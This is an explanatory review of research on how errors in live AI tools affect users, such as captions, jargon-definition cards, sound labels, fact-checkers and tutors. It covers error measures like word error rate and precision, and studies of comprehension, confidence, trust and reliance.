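# How errors in real-time AI information tools affect users, and what correcting and editing do to their understanding

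## What kinds of error do live AI information tools make, and how is their effect on users measured?

Real-time information tools use AI to caption, explain, summarise, label or describe an event while the user is still following it. Live captions on a video call are the most familiar kind. Others define technical terms as a speaker uses them, take notes during a lecture, or mark each point in a discussion as an advantage or a drawback. All of them make mistakes, and users encounter the mistakes while most of their attention is on what someone else is saying.

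Some live AI tools define unfamiliar terms as they come up. For example, a product manager watching a researcher present work on deep learning for satellite images might see a card with a one-sentence definition of "remote sensing", replaced seconds later by one for "segmentation". Without the cards, she would probably not have asked about either term. For *Personalized Real-time Jargon Support for Online Meetings*, Song, Au and colleagues (2025) had 16 professionals keep a diary of unfamiliar terms in their real meetings. Of the 123 terms they noted, the professionals waited for an explanation in 56 cases and interrupted to ask in only 6. Song and colleagues then built ParseJargon, which shows definition cards in Zoom meetings. StopGap, a prototype that Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025) describe in *Exploring the Design Space of Real-time LLM Knowledge Support Systems*, does the same for technical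 videos.

### How an error travels

Such a tool works in four steps. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio. A language model detects the terms in the transcript that need a card or, in a labelling tool, classifies each item. A language model then writes the explanation, and the interface displays it. (ParseJargon uses one prompt to detect and explain terms, and another to remove those that the user's short profile suggests they already know.) Each step receives only the output of the step before it. The model that writes the definition usually receives the text without the audio, so if the recogniser got a word wrong, the user may see a correct definition of the wrong word.

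Tests of speech systems provide many examples of errors, though they don't involve users. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) describes a recogniser that transcribed "mountie" as "Amante", which removed the clue to Canada. In a question about ringworm from *VākQA* (2026), a benchmark of spoken questions in Telugu, the recogniser replaced the name of the disease with a similar-sounding, unrelated word. The language model answered "fungus" when given the correct text and "heat" when given the transcript. Across the benchmark, machine transcripts made the answers worse for 11.9% of questions and better for 4.8%.

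Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, found that speech recognition errors lowered the scores of stronger and weaker language models by similar proportions. They synthesised 1,500 spoken questions, added noise at seven levels, and gave the transcripts to four language models along with the passage that held the answer. In one transcript, "the Qing dynasty" became "the first dynasty". When the recogniser got about 7% of characters wrong, the models kept roughly 96% of the score they reached on perfect text. When it got half the characters wrong, they kept about 67%. Warning the models of transcription errors in the prompt did not reliably help. These models are small by current standards, and today's best would probably recover more from context. But a model that took in the audio directly did better than the chain of recogniser and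 language model at every noise level, which suggests that much of the information was lost in transcription.

Correcting a transcript can also introduce errors. In *OSynth* (2026), an evaluation of meeting tools, a language model corrected the transcript before later steps used it. This was safe when the transcript was nearly right, but when it was poor, the model could start summarising and remove the speaker's words without any sign of a cut. Captions corrected this way might well look better to someone reading along than the raw ones.

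Later steps can introduce errors even when the transcript is perfect. Song and colleagues warn that a model might expand a company's internal acronym "TSU" as "Texas Southern University" when the speaker means the Technology Strategy Unit. A correct card can also arrive after the speaker has moved on.

### Hallucination and misclassification

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination, though people often use the word for any wrong output from a language model. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, collected 333 definitions from papers in many fields and found no consistent one; some writers preferred other terms, such as "fabrication". Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace how the meaning changed. In machine translation it first meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation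 then used it for anything the source did not support, even if it was true. With chatbots it came to mean false statements about the world.

In their example, a model reads a passage which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This answer is a hallucination by the standard of summarisation, because it contradicts the passage, but it is correct by the standard of general question answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat hallucinations as "plausible falsehoods", one kind of error among several.

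For live tools, hallucination is best defined narrowly, as output that reads as fact but has no support in the input or in the world. The Holmes reply doesn't meet this definition, but a card that presents a made-up meaning for a technical term as fact does, as does a caption for words that nobody spoke. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) records a case in which someone said "ripped ocean jumper" and the speech recogniser produced "Thank you."

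How often speech recognisers invent text depends heavily on the audio. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites two earlier results for Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that about 1% of its transcriptions contained unsupported content, and Barański and colleagues found in 2025 that one version produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) reports rates between 21% and 44% for seven recognisers, but its dataset was built to catch hallucinations, using the clips on which the recognisers disagreed most, so those figures don't show the rate in an ordinary meeting.

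Misclassification means putting a real item that the speaker mentioned in the wrong category, such as marking a familiar word as jargon or an advantage as a drawback. Misclassification is not always easy to distinguish from invention. The "TSU" card is closer to a wrong choice between meanings than to an invention, because Texas Southern University exists and the initials fit, but the listener is misinformed either way.

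### Counting the errors

A tool that decides which items to flag can miss an item it should have flagged or raise a false alarm by flagging one it should not have. Recall is the share of items needing a flag that got one, and precision is the share of flags that were right.

Suppose the speakers in an hour-long meeting use 40 terms that the product manager does not know. The tool flags 60 terms, including 36 of those 40.

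- Recall is 36 out of 40, or 90%, with 4 misses.
- Precision is 36 out of 60, or 60%, with 24 false alarms.

If 5% of the explanations are fabricated, 3 of the 60 cards are false, and about 2 of those concern terms she needed, assuming the false cards are spread evenly. Precision and recall both count those 2 cards as successes because the tool was right to flag the terms, even though the explanations are false. The scores also apply only to this listener. A colleague with a doctorate in earth science could find only 10 of the same 60 cards useful in the same meeting.

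Precision and recall often diverge in practice. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tested how well two older language models could spot hallucinated transcripts. GPT-4o mini caught 62.6% of them (recall), but only 30.1% of its flags were right (precision). Gemini 2.0 Flash caught just 35.7%, and half its flags were right. Both scored about 41% on F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall, but GPT-4o mini would have given users many needless warnings, while Gemini would have left many hallucinations unmarked.

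In a live tool, precision is also much easier to measure than recall. Song and colleagues had participants rate each term in the finished glossary as helpful or not, which gives a kind of precision. But participants can't rate a term that never appeared, so to count misses, a researcher needs a separate list of everything the listener did not know.

For captions the standard measure is word error rate. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) gives the usual formula:

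WER = (S + I + D) / N × 100%

Here S, I and D are the numbers of substituted, inserted and deleted words, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. If a speaker says "we use remote sensing data" and the caption reads "we use remote sending data", the rate is one in five, or 20%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. In one of Atwany and colleagues' cases, "it can't be done" became a sentence about starting with the first one, which gave an error rate of 180%.

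The measure's main weakness is that it gives every word the same weight. Atwany and colleagues cite the line "hungry action hippos fruit", which was transcribed as "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?" The error rate is 75%, but human judges did not consider it a hallucination, and a reader can see at once that something is wrong. By contrast, Barański and colleagues found hallucinations in transcripts with error rates as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in sixteen.

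Word error rate also doesn't track users' opinions very well. Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, had 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, rate clips recorded from live television. When the captions were synchronised with the sound, automatic captions had about half the word error rate of the broadcasters' own (17.2% against 33.8%), but viewers rated the two almost the same, at 5.20 and 5.09 out of 7. Across clips, error rate correlated with ratings at −0.69 for the broadcast captions but only −0.39 for the automatic ones, so it is a weaker guide to viewers' opinions of AI captions, which matter most here.

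### What live use changes

Someone reading a document with an AI-written explanation beside it can stop, reread and look things up, but in a meeting the speaker keeps talking. To imitate this, the StopGap study used recorded videos that participants could pause but not rewind. Each card was guaranteed only 5 seconds on screen, and participants could not return to it after a new one appeared. ParseJargon normally shows a new term for at least 7 seconds, and its designers added a glossary that stays open after complaints about reading time.

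Information that disappears is harder to learn from when there is a lot of it. In *Cognitive load theory and the effects of transient information*, Leahy and Sweller (2016) taught people to read a contour map and found that long instructions worked less well spoken than written. When the instructions were very short, the spoken version worked better. Their explanation is that listeners must hold earlier words in working memory while they make sense of the next ones. They did not test cards that scroll away, but a long definition on a card shown for seven seconds may cause the same problem.

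These tools also divide users' attention. A caption user follows text and picture together, and a listener with explanation cards has a third thing to watch. Delay makes this worse. When Thompson and colleagues restored the original broadcast delay, typically 7 to 12 seconds, viewers' ratings of their own understanding fell from 5.65 to 4.74 out of 7. A two-second delay on automatic captions lowered ratings only from 5.70 to 5.49. One viewer described seeing people cheer, trying to work out why, and missing everything said in the meantime. Viewers could replay the recorded clips, so a real broadcast may well be harder to follow.

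All this leaves users little time to check a doubtful card, and checking takes up the attention that the card was supposed to save. The diarists in Song and colleagues' study looked up 39 of their 123 unfamiliar terms during or around meetings, and 10 of the 16 complained that searching pulled them away from what people were saying.

### Four things that errors can affect

A wrong card may change what a user understands, how sure they feel, what they think of the tool, and what they do. Researchers should measure these effects separately, though some may not.

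Comprehension is how well users understand the material, as shown by a test. Liu and colleagues gave StopGap's users a short quiz on each video. Song and colleagues had listeners write a takeaway and a question for each talk, which the presenter graded without knowing who had written them. Confidence is how sure users are of their own understanding, and a rating scale is enough to measure it. The two are easy to confuse, partly because researchers label them loosely. For example, Song and colleagues asked "How confident do you feel in your understanding of the presentation?" and called the answers self-reported comprehension. Thompson and colleagues explicitly distinguish a viewer's own estimate of understanding from a quiz score.

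Trust is how reliable users say or believe the tool is, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is acting on the tool's output, regardless of stated trust, so researchers measure it by observing whether users repeat the tool's definition, keep its note, or change an answer to match its output. Over-reliance is following wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. To tell them apart, researchers have to know which outputs were wrong, and the simplest way is to insert the errors themselves.

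Suppose a card tells the product manager, fluently but falsely, that "pre-training" means cleaning the data before a model learns from it. Afterwards she rates her understanding of the talk at 5 out of 5 but gets the quiz question on pre-training wrong. She rates the tool's reliability at 2 out of 5 because she is wary of AI in general. Then she emails the researcher to ask how many people will be needed to clean the data for pre-training. Her confidence is high but her comprehension is poor, and she has relied on the tool completely despite not trusting it. A study that collected only her ratings would have missed both her misunderstanding and her reliance on the tool.

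### Editing the text or correcting the system

Many tools let the user respond to a mistake, using one of two kinds of control that look alike on screen. An editing feature changes the text, label or note in front of the user but not the model. For instance, the live lecture tool in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025) puts a text editor next to its running AI notes. With feedback correction, the system uses the correction to change its later output. Thompson and colleagues mention one such system, EvolveCaptions, which adapts the speech recogniser to each user in real time.

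If the product manager rewrites the false card on pre-training, she corrects her own notes, but the tool may produce the same false definition next week. If she sends a correction to a system that learns from it, next week's card may improve, but the false one stays in today's notes. A single control can do both, but users cannot always tell which it does or what the system will learn from it. ParseJargon, for example, has "like" and "dislike" buttons on its terms and adds the ratings to the prompt that filters out words the user already knows. A user who presses "dislike" because a definition is false therefore changes which terms the tool will show her, but not how it explains them.

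## What happens when the tool flags the wrong thing or gives it the wrong label?

A user can see a false alarm because the unnecessary card appears on her screen, but a miss leaves nothing to notice. Most research on how these errors affect people following a talk covers two tools that explain jargon, StopGap and ParseJargon. In the main experiment on each, researchers removed some of the likely errors beforehand, so participants complained mostly about cards that did not suit them individually. Studies of live television captions and AI fact-checks examine errors that nobody had removed.

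### Misses and false alarms from a hand-checked list

Liu and colleagues tested StopGap on 24 employees of one company who knew little about biology. Each heard two three-minute talks on cell biology by the same speaker. They used only StopGap for one talk, and for the other they could look things up however they liked, such as with Google or ChatGPT, but without StopGap. One group saw the talks with their visuals, and another only heard them. After each talk, participants took a quiz and rated their workload.

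Participants scored an average of 3.42 out of 4 on the quiz with StopGap and 3.25 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain it. It was about a fifth of the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), and a study with 24 people would probably not detect an effect that small even if it were real. The quiz may also have been too easy, since at least half the participants got full marks with StopGap. These scores don't establish Liu and colleagues' claim that the tool "enhanced people's understanding".

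Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions either. On a 21-point scale, participants rated the effort needed to understand the talk at 11.63 with StopGap and 14.21 without it, and mental demand at 13.96 with it and 14.75 without. Their ratings of stress or annoyance were slightly higher with the tool (10.58 against 10.15).

Liu and colleagues chose the terms and checked the explanations by hand, so the experiment did not test how a live model's errors affect users. They ran StopGap ten times and kept the terms it flagged in more than half the runs, which left nine for each talk. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and an expert in the field refined them. Every participant saw cards for the same terms, and probably few, if any, were false.

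Even this list was wrong for some users. One participant expected cards for certain terms, kept watching for them, and stopped fully following the video. Another looked over at a card for "therapeutic", found that it explained a word they already knew, and felt it had distracted them from the talk. These are remarks from interviews, so they don't show how often this happens. But the first shows that a missing card can be worse than having no tool, because people wait for a card only if they have learned to expect one.

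Users probably notice only some of the misses. One participant had confused "pathogenesis" with "photosynthesis" and realised it only when a card appeared. Without the card, this person would have had no reason to wait for an explanation or look the word up. The misses that users complain about are therefore likely to be less harmful, because users at least know they have not understood something.

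A card may not help even when the tool flags the right term. One card defined "microtubules" using the terms "tubulin" and "eukaryotic cells", which one participant didn't know either. Another compared a biological process to malfunctioning factory machines that make harmful products. Its reader imagined throwing the waste out of the window and waiting for the machines to start making something good.

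### Defining the same terms for everyone

ParseJargon's personal filter is meant to hide cards that listeners don't need, like the one for "therapeutic", but such a filter may also remove terms they do need explained. In a diary study reported in *Breaking the Curse of Knowledge* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025), professionals took a passive approach, such as waiting for an explanation, to 42.3% of the unfamiliar terms from their own field and 60.7% of those from other fields. The professionals also found both waiting and searching less helpful for terms from other fields. If a tool misses a term from a field that the listener doesn't know, the listener is therefore unlikely to learn its meaning another way.

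To test the filter, Song and colleagues asked seven interns at a technology company to record ten-minute talks about their projects. Each intern then watched the other six talks without pausing, two in each of three conditions:

- captions only
- captions with definitions of every term that ParseJargon judged to be jargon
- captions with definitions filtered by a one-sentence profile of the listener's education and job.

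This gave 14 viewings per condition. The researchers corrected the transcripts by hand, so caption errors played no part.

| Average per viewing | Captions only | Same terms for everyone | Personalised terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own understanding (1–5) | 3.07 | 3.79 | 4.29 |
| Engagement (1–5) | 3.93 | 3.64 | 4.29 |
| Perceived value of the work (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.93 | 4.43 |
| Presenter's grade for relevance (1–5) | 3.64 | 4.43 | 4.39 |
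| Presenter's grade for depth (1–5) | 3.25 | 3.68 | 4.04 |
| Terms defined | none | 22.57 | 9.71 |
| Terms the listener found helpful | none | 10.29 | 7.64 |

The presenters' grades for listeners' takeaways and questions come closest to testing comprehension here. Both versions of the tool significantly raised the grade for relevance. After a talk on predicting the ocean's surface, a listener who had only captions asked what the study meant for real life, while one who had personalised terms asked about the benefit of a particular loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training.

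Defining the same terms for everyone thus seems to have helped people understand the talks, but their engagement fell. This is probably because a listener needed only about ten of the definitions in each talk and didn't need about twelve others. She couldn't tell which ones she needed without looking, and every look took her attention away from the speaker. With nearly 23 terms in ten minutes, a new definition appeared about every 27 seconds. This version also had no minimum display time and could show three definitions at once. Six of the seven participants said the number of definitions overwhelmed them, and one called it offensive because "the system treats me like I know nothing".

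However, the fall in engagement may not be real. *ParseJargon* (Song, Au et al., 2026) reports the full statistics for the same experiment and gives a p-value of 0.74 for the fall. If unfiltered definitions had no effect on engagement, a difference at least this large would still appear about three times in four. The evidence for the rise in confidence is stronger (p = 0.03), though all 42 viewings came from the same seven people. The interviews are better evidence of overload than the engagement ratings.

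Personalisation raised precision from 47% to 78%, but it may also have caused misses. The personalised list had about ten fewer unhelpful terms per talk than the unfiltered one, but also nearly three fewer helpful ones. Each listener saw a given talk in only one condition, so some of that gap could be chance, but the filter probably removed some definitions that people needed. Listeners still rated the personalised list higher, so avoiding ten false alarms seems to have mattered more to them than two or three misses, although they could hardly object to losing definitions they had never seen. Song and colleagues asked them to write down any terms they still didn't understand, but the notes couldn't be used to count misses because they mixed missed terms with unclear definitions and cards that disappeared too soon.

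The filter also depends on what users say about themselves. One participant, an applied mathematician, had once launched a start-up but left it out of the profile, so ParseJargon kept defining business terms the participant already knew.

Song and colleagues also tried ParseJargon in one real meeting, a 45-minute weekly meeting of a ten-person team, using live captions and a smaller, faster model. Afterwards the team rated how much it had improved comprehension and engagement compared with their usual way of dealing with jargon. The averages were 3.9 and 3.6 out of 5, respectively, and opinions varied widely. Two people gave it low ratings because it picked the wrong terms, though one of them thought it would be "tremendously helpful" if it worked properly. Song and colleagues blame caption errors, the weaker model and the small amount of jargon in the meeting, but did not measure how much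 each contributed. The trial shows that live errors can put some users off, but it had no comprehension test or comparison meeting, so it can't show how those errors affect understanding.

Later versions of the work focus on improving the filter. In a June 2026 revision of *Breaking the Curse of Knowledge*, users can give feedback during a meeting and carry a personal glossary from one meeting to the next. Song and colleagues tested these features mainly by simulation, using data from the seven interns. The July 2026 paper omits the diary study and the real meeting and adds a speed test. With GPT-4o, the larger model from the experiment, personalised definitions typically took 1.6 seconds, and 95% took less than 3.5 seconds. A caption typically stayed on screen for about 4 seconds. These figures exclude delays in the captioning itself and on the user's device, but they suggest that a live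 tool can keep up without using a weaker model.

### Caption errors that viewers can't see

Caption users normally see the speech recogniser's or captioner's errors uncorrected. *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of recorded broadcasts. In the pilot, 22 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers watched 20 short clips without sound. Sixteen clips had the original live captions, and four had professional captions made afterwards that were about 99% accurate. Viewers rated the quality of the live captions at an average of 3.09 out of 7 and the professional ones at 5.28. They reported errors in every clip. For two of the four clips with professional captions, half the viewers thought they had seen mistakes.

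Word error rate predicted these opinions poorly, with a correlation of only −0.26 with quality ratings and −0.16 with viewers' ratings of their own understanding. The main study had 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers and 17 hearing viewers. This time the clips had sound, and the researchers removed the delay between speech and captions. The correlation between word error rate and quality ratings was −0.36 for captions that appeared a few lines at a time and −0.44 for scrolling captions. Both correlations are about as weak as the link Thompson and colleagues found for automatic captions.

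A viewer who can't hear the speech has nothing to compare the captions with. Suppose a newsreader says "the road is now closed" and the caption reads "the road is not closed". A deaf viewer reads a plausible sentence and learns the opposite of the truth, while a hearing viewer notices the mismatch. The main study is consistent with this. Hearing viewers complained about errors in the live captions much more than deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers did, relative to the professional captions. Lower expectations may also have contributed. One deaf participant noticed mistakes but didn't mind them, reasoning that live television can't have "awesome captions". A tolerant rating therefore doesn't mean that the viewer understood correctly.

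Word error rate also leaves out much of what viewers care about. Before calculating it, researchers strip out punctuation, speakers' names and descriptions of sounds. Viewers relied on some of this information, and one deaf participant had to keep looking up from the captions to work out who was talking. Several viewers complained about timing even though the researchers had aligned the captions with the sound. Others said the captions covered place names or news items.

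Arroyo Chavez and colleagues tested ACE2, a measure that gives more weight to words that are hard to guess from context and to errors that change the meaning. It tracked quality ratings somewhat better than word error rate did. For captions that appeared a few lines at a time, its correlation with the ratings was −0.63, which accounts for about 40% of the variation in ratings between clips, compared with 13% for word error rate. For scrolling captions, ACE2 accounted for 28% and word error rate for 19%.

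Viewers in both groups also said they understood less with the live captions than with the professional ones. But the researchers did not quiz them on the clips, so these ratings probably understate the harm from errors that read smoothly.

### Wrong labels for sounds

Deaf users of sound-recognition apps also depend on text for something they can't hear. *ProtoSound* (2022) describes a phone app that learns sounds from users' own recordings. In everyday locations it was right 87.4% of the time, so it mislabelled about one sound in eight. Some of the sounds it confused were very similar, such as knocking and chopping, or the barks of two different dogs. If the app labels chopping as knocking, the user goes to the door for nothing and discovers the mistake. If it labels knocking as chopping, a visitor may give up and leave, and the user may never find out.

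Some of the errors came from the users. About 10% of their recordings were faulty, mostly because the named sound was missing or another sound of interest was also present.

A correct label can also mislead. In *UbiHearo*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 deaf and hard-of-hearing people about alerts on their phones. Eighty-five wanted advice on what to do as well as a label, and 67 of those 85 said a label alone was not enough to judge how urgent a sound was or how to respond. When asked about advice that stays the same wherever the user is, 78% considered it ineffective or misleading for car horns, and 95% for thunder. Someone crossing a road has to pay attention to a car horn that they could ignore indoors.

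These answers came from a questionnaire with prepared examples, and Wu and colleagues did not observe how people reacted to wrong labels. The *ProtoSound* field test measured the app's accuracy, which also doesn't show how its mistakes affected users. Little is known about how often deaf users act on a wrong sound label or how soon they notice the mistake.

### Wrong verdicts on claims

A tool that maps a discussion might label an advantage as a drawback, and a live fact-checker might label a true statement as false. *LiveFC* (V and Setty, 2024) describes a system that transcribes a debate, picks out factual claims, searches for evidence and labels each claim as supported or disputed within seconds. The system labelled 691 claims in the first US presidential debate of 2024.

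The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had checked 30 claims from the debate, and LiveFC found all of them. Its labels had a weighted F1 score of 87% against PolitiFact's, which would be consistent with about four disagreements in 30. LiveFC also flagged some claims that were not worth checking. V and Setty removed these afterwards, but people watching live would have seen them. V and Setty did not test how the labels affected viewers' beliefs, so the evidence on that comes from studies of news headlines, which people read at their own pace.

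In an early experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline. The model correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other 2. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only 3, called 4 false and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, puts the model's accuracy at 52% if "unsure" counts as wrong.

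When ChatGPT called a true headline false, the share of people who believed it was 12.75 percentage points lower than among those who saw no fact-check. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief was 9.12 points higher. Overall, the AI fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by humans improved their discernment by 18 points. The figures for wrong and unsure verdicts come from an unplanned exploratory analysis of only four and two headlines respectively, so their exact size could depend heavily on those particular stories.

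In 2026, He, Horne and Nevo, in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, tested a much better fact-checker. Their chatbots used GPT-5.1 with web search and gave the right verdict on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot and whether the headline was true. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated how far they trusted each headline on a five-point scale, discussed it with a chatbot, and rated it again. The table shows the average change in trust in the headline, with the first experiment before the second. (Trust in the chatbot is a separate matter.)

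| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 / +1.09 | −0.78 / −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 / −1.02 | +0.45 / +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 / +0.19 | −0.49 / −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust by about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Participants could see the chatbot's sources and ask unlimited questions, but on average wrong verdicts still misled them. They resisted more when the chatbot endorsed a false headline, perhaps because the story itself seemed doubtful. The comparison is imperfect because the chatbots' mistakes arose naturally and may have involved unusual headlines. Wrong verdicts are rarer than they were with ChatGPT 3.5, but people who receive one still follow it.

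The effect of an uncertain verdict is less clear. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, it made people more likely to believe false headlines, whereas He and colleagues found that it made people trust such headlines less. Wording may explain some of the difference. ChatGPT 3.5 often said that a story was possible but that it had no information, which a reader could take as mild support, while the label "unverifiable" in He and colleagues' study sounds more like a warning.

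Failing to flag a false claim can also change what people believe. A 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that people may take false content to be true when it carries no warning label. In a debate where hundreds of claims get a label within seconds, viewers could easily make the same assumption about a false claim the tool missed.

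## What does a fabricated explanation do to a user's understanding?

Unlike a wrong label alone, a false explanation gives users a reason to believe the false verdict. Most experiments on how false explanations affect comprehension come from tutoring, where learners work at their own pace and researchers can test them on what the AI got wrong. Two experiments presented at the same conference in July 2025 seem to contradict each other. In one, a chatbot's errors cut learners' scores by at least half. In the other, people whose feedback always contained errors learned more than people who got no feedback.

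### Two tutoring experiments

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a statistics chatbot and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic a learner was studying. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an announcement by Li's university, the 177 participants worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. Every chatbot answer had a button for reporting problems, and participants were offered a small cash bonus for using it. Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for those whose chatbot made no errors.

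Some learners probably avoided an error without reporting it. About 25 to 30 of every hundred answers were correct, and learners who reported an error could account for only about 15 of those, even if they all solved the problem.

Learners who had used chatbots less, and those who were not native English speakers, were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered scores most among women and among people who knew less statistics to begin with. It is unclear why women's scores fell further. Beginners' scores probably fell further because some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, and a beginner knows too little for that to happen often. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did.

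In the second experiment, *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners on a mathematics tutoring platform to one of four groups. Everyone worked on twelve problems. One group got accurate AI feedback, one got feedback that contained errors half the time, one got feedback that always contained errors, and one got no feedback. Learners answered the same questions before and after each lesson, and the researchers measured learning by the rise in their scores.

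The groups with accurate feedback and with constant errors both improved significantly, and more than the group with no feedback. Learners who faced constant errors were also more confused than those without feedback and spent longer on the problems. Learners thought the feedback was less accurate when it contained more errors, and those who started with more knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback.

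In their abstract, Steinbach and colleagues state that the group with constant errors found the feedback more useful than the other two feedback groups did, but also that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. These claims contradict each other, so the abstract doesn't show whether learners valued the wrong feedback.

### Why the results differ

Part of the contradiction comes from the studies' different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared a chatbot that made errors with one that didn't, whereas the surprising result in the mathematics study comes from comparing wrong feedback with none. Wrong feedback could easily be worse than accurate feedback but better than none. This is probably not the whole explanation, though, because Steinbach and colleagues don't report that constant errors led to less learning than accurate feedback.

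The kind of error probably matters more. Feedback that contains an error can still be partly right. A tutor might solve 3x + 6 = 21 by correctly subtracting 6 and dividing by 3, but then give the answer as 4. A learner who puts 4 back into the equation gets 18 and can see that something is wrong. A statistics chatbot might instead explain that a p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. This common misconception sounds reasonable, and a beginner has no quick way to test it. Li and colleagues aimed their errors at the topic the learner was studying, so the second example is probably closer to their study. Steinbach and colleagues did not separate types of error and recommend that future studies do so.

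It is also easier to recognize the errors of a tutor that is always wrong than those of one that is wrong now and then. Steinbach and colleagues report significant learning in the groups that received no errors or constant errors, but not in the group whose feedback was wrong half the time. Perhaps those learners trusted the wrong half because the other half was right. The evidence is weak, because a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another don't show that the two groups differ. If the pattern is real, it is bad news for users of live tools, because those tools are right most of the time.

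Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners who noticed the errors spent more time on the feedback and thought harder about it. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites earlier research that gives this some support. In that research, students who corrected wrong solutions understood the material better than those who studied only correct ones. But nobody has shown that the extra time caused the learning in the mathematics study. A learner who knows a solution is wrong and has to fix it is also in a different position from one who believes it.

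Making learners suspicious of a tool doesn't seem to be enough to protect their understanding. Nagashima and colleagues warned some seventh-graders in Tokyo that their mathematics tutor, a cartoon fox, could make mistakes, although it never did. The warned pupils asked for more hints (1.09 per step against 0.75) but made errors about as often as the others. Many pupils missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so the study can't show whether the warned pupils learned more. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but they still had to find the right ones, and the effects on learning were mixed.

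The two 2025 studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues' participants could use the chatbot while they solved the practice problems, so they lost marks for repeating its wrong answers whether they believed them or copied them without thinking. These scores therefore mix reliance with comprehension. Steinbach and colleagues compared test scores from before and after the lesson, which is a better measure of comprehension, but they did not test whether the learning lasted.

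Other research suggests that the harm can continue after people stop using the AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Spitzer and colleagues in which participants identified architectural styles with help from an AI that explained its answers in text. Incorrect explanations made participants worse at the task when they later did it alone.

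Baer and colleagues' experiment shows that the harm from errors doesn't always grow in proportion to their number. In it, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify charts, using highlights that supposedly marked the part of each chart the AI had relied on. People predicted less accurately when the highlights were 70% correct than when they were fully correct, but reducing correctness to 55% didn't lower their accuracy further. The result for 85% was inconclusive. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so accurate predictions don't guarantee correct understanding. The experiment tested understanding of an AI's decisions, which may work differently from understanding a talk.

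The two tutoring studies are probably compatible. Wrong feedback does less harm when learners can see that it is wrong and work out the right answer, and much more when the error is plausible and they can't check it. Li and colleagues' study was a quasi-experiment, so it is less certain that the errors caused the whole difference in scores. But the gap was at least 30 percentage points, and differences between the groups would have to be very large to account for all of it.

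### Errors that confuse and errors that nobody notices

A learner can come to believe a plausible error without feeling the confusion that would signal something is wrong. The errors that language models make on their own, as opposed to those researchers plant, often seem to be of this kind.

*Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) describes an AI tutor, built on the older model GPT-4o, that entrants to the German Physics Olympiad could use for practice. Reviewers found errors in 13 of 64 cases, including wrong physical concepts and unsuitable strategies, but only two students mentioned an error in their comments. On the problem with the most ratings, students rated incorrect feedback 4.0 out of 5 for correctness and correct feedback 4.3. Only nine of those ratings were for incorrect feedback, so the study could have missed a real difference,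 but these strong students still noticed very little.

One student who did object had solved the problem correctly using unusual axes, and the tutor had rejected the solution. That kind of error is relatively easy to notice because it contradicts work the student has already done and is sure of. A false statement about a concept the student has never studied is harder to notice because it doesn't conflict with anything the student knows.

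Giving the model the right answer doesn't prevent such errors. In Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch's *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (2025), 70 students in Munich took a mock statistics exam and received feedback from GPT-4, which had the lecturers' solutions. About 7% of the 2,389 messages contained errors, from technical slips to misleading explanations of concepts. That is an average of two or three of the roughly 34 messages each student received. Today's models would probably make fewer mistakes, but a student who has read 30 good explanations has little reason to doubt the next one.

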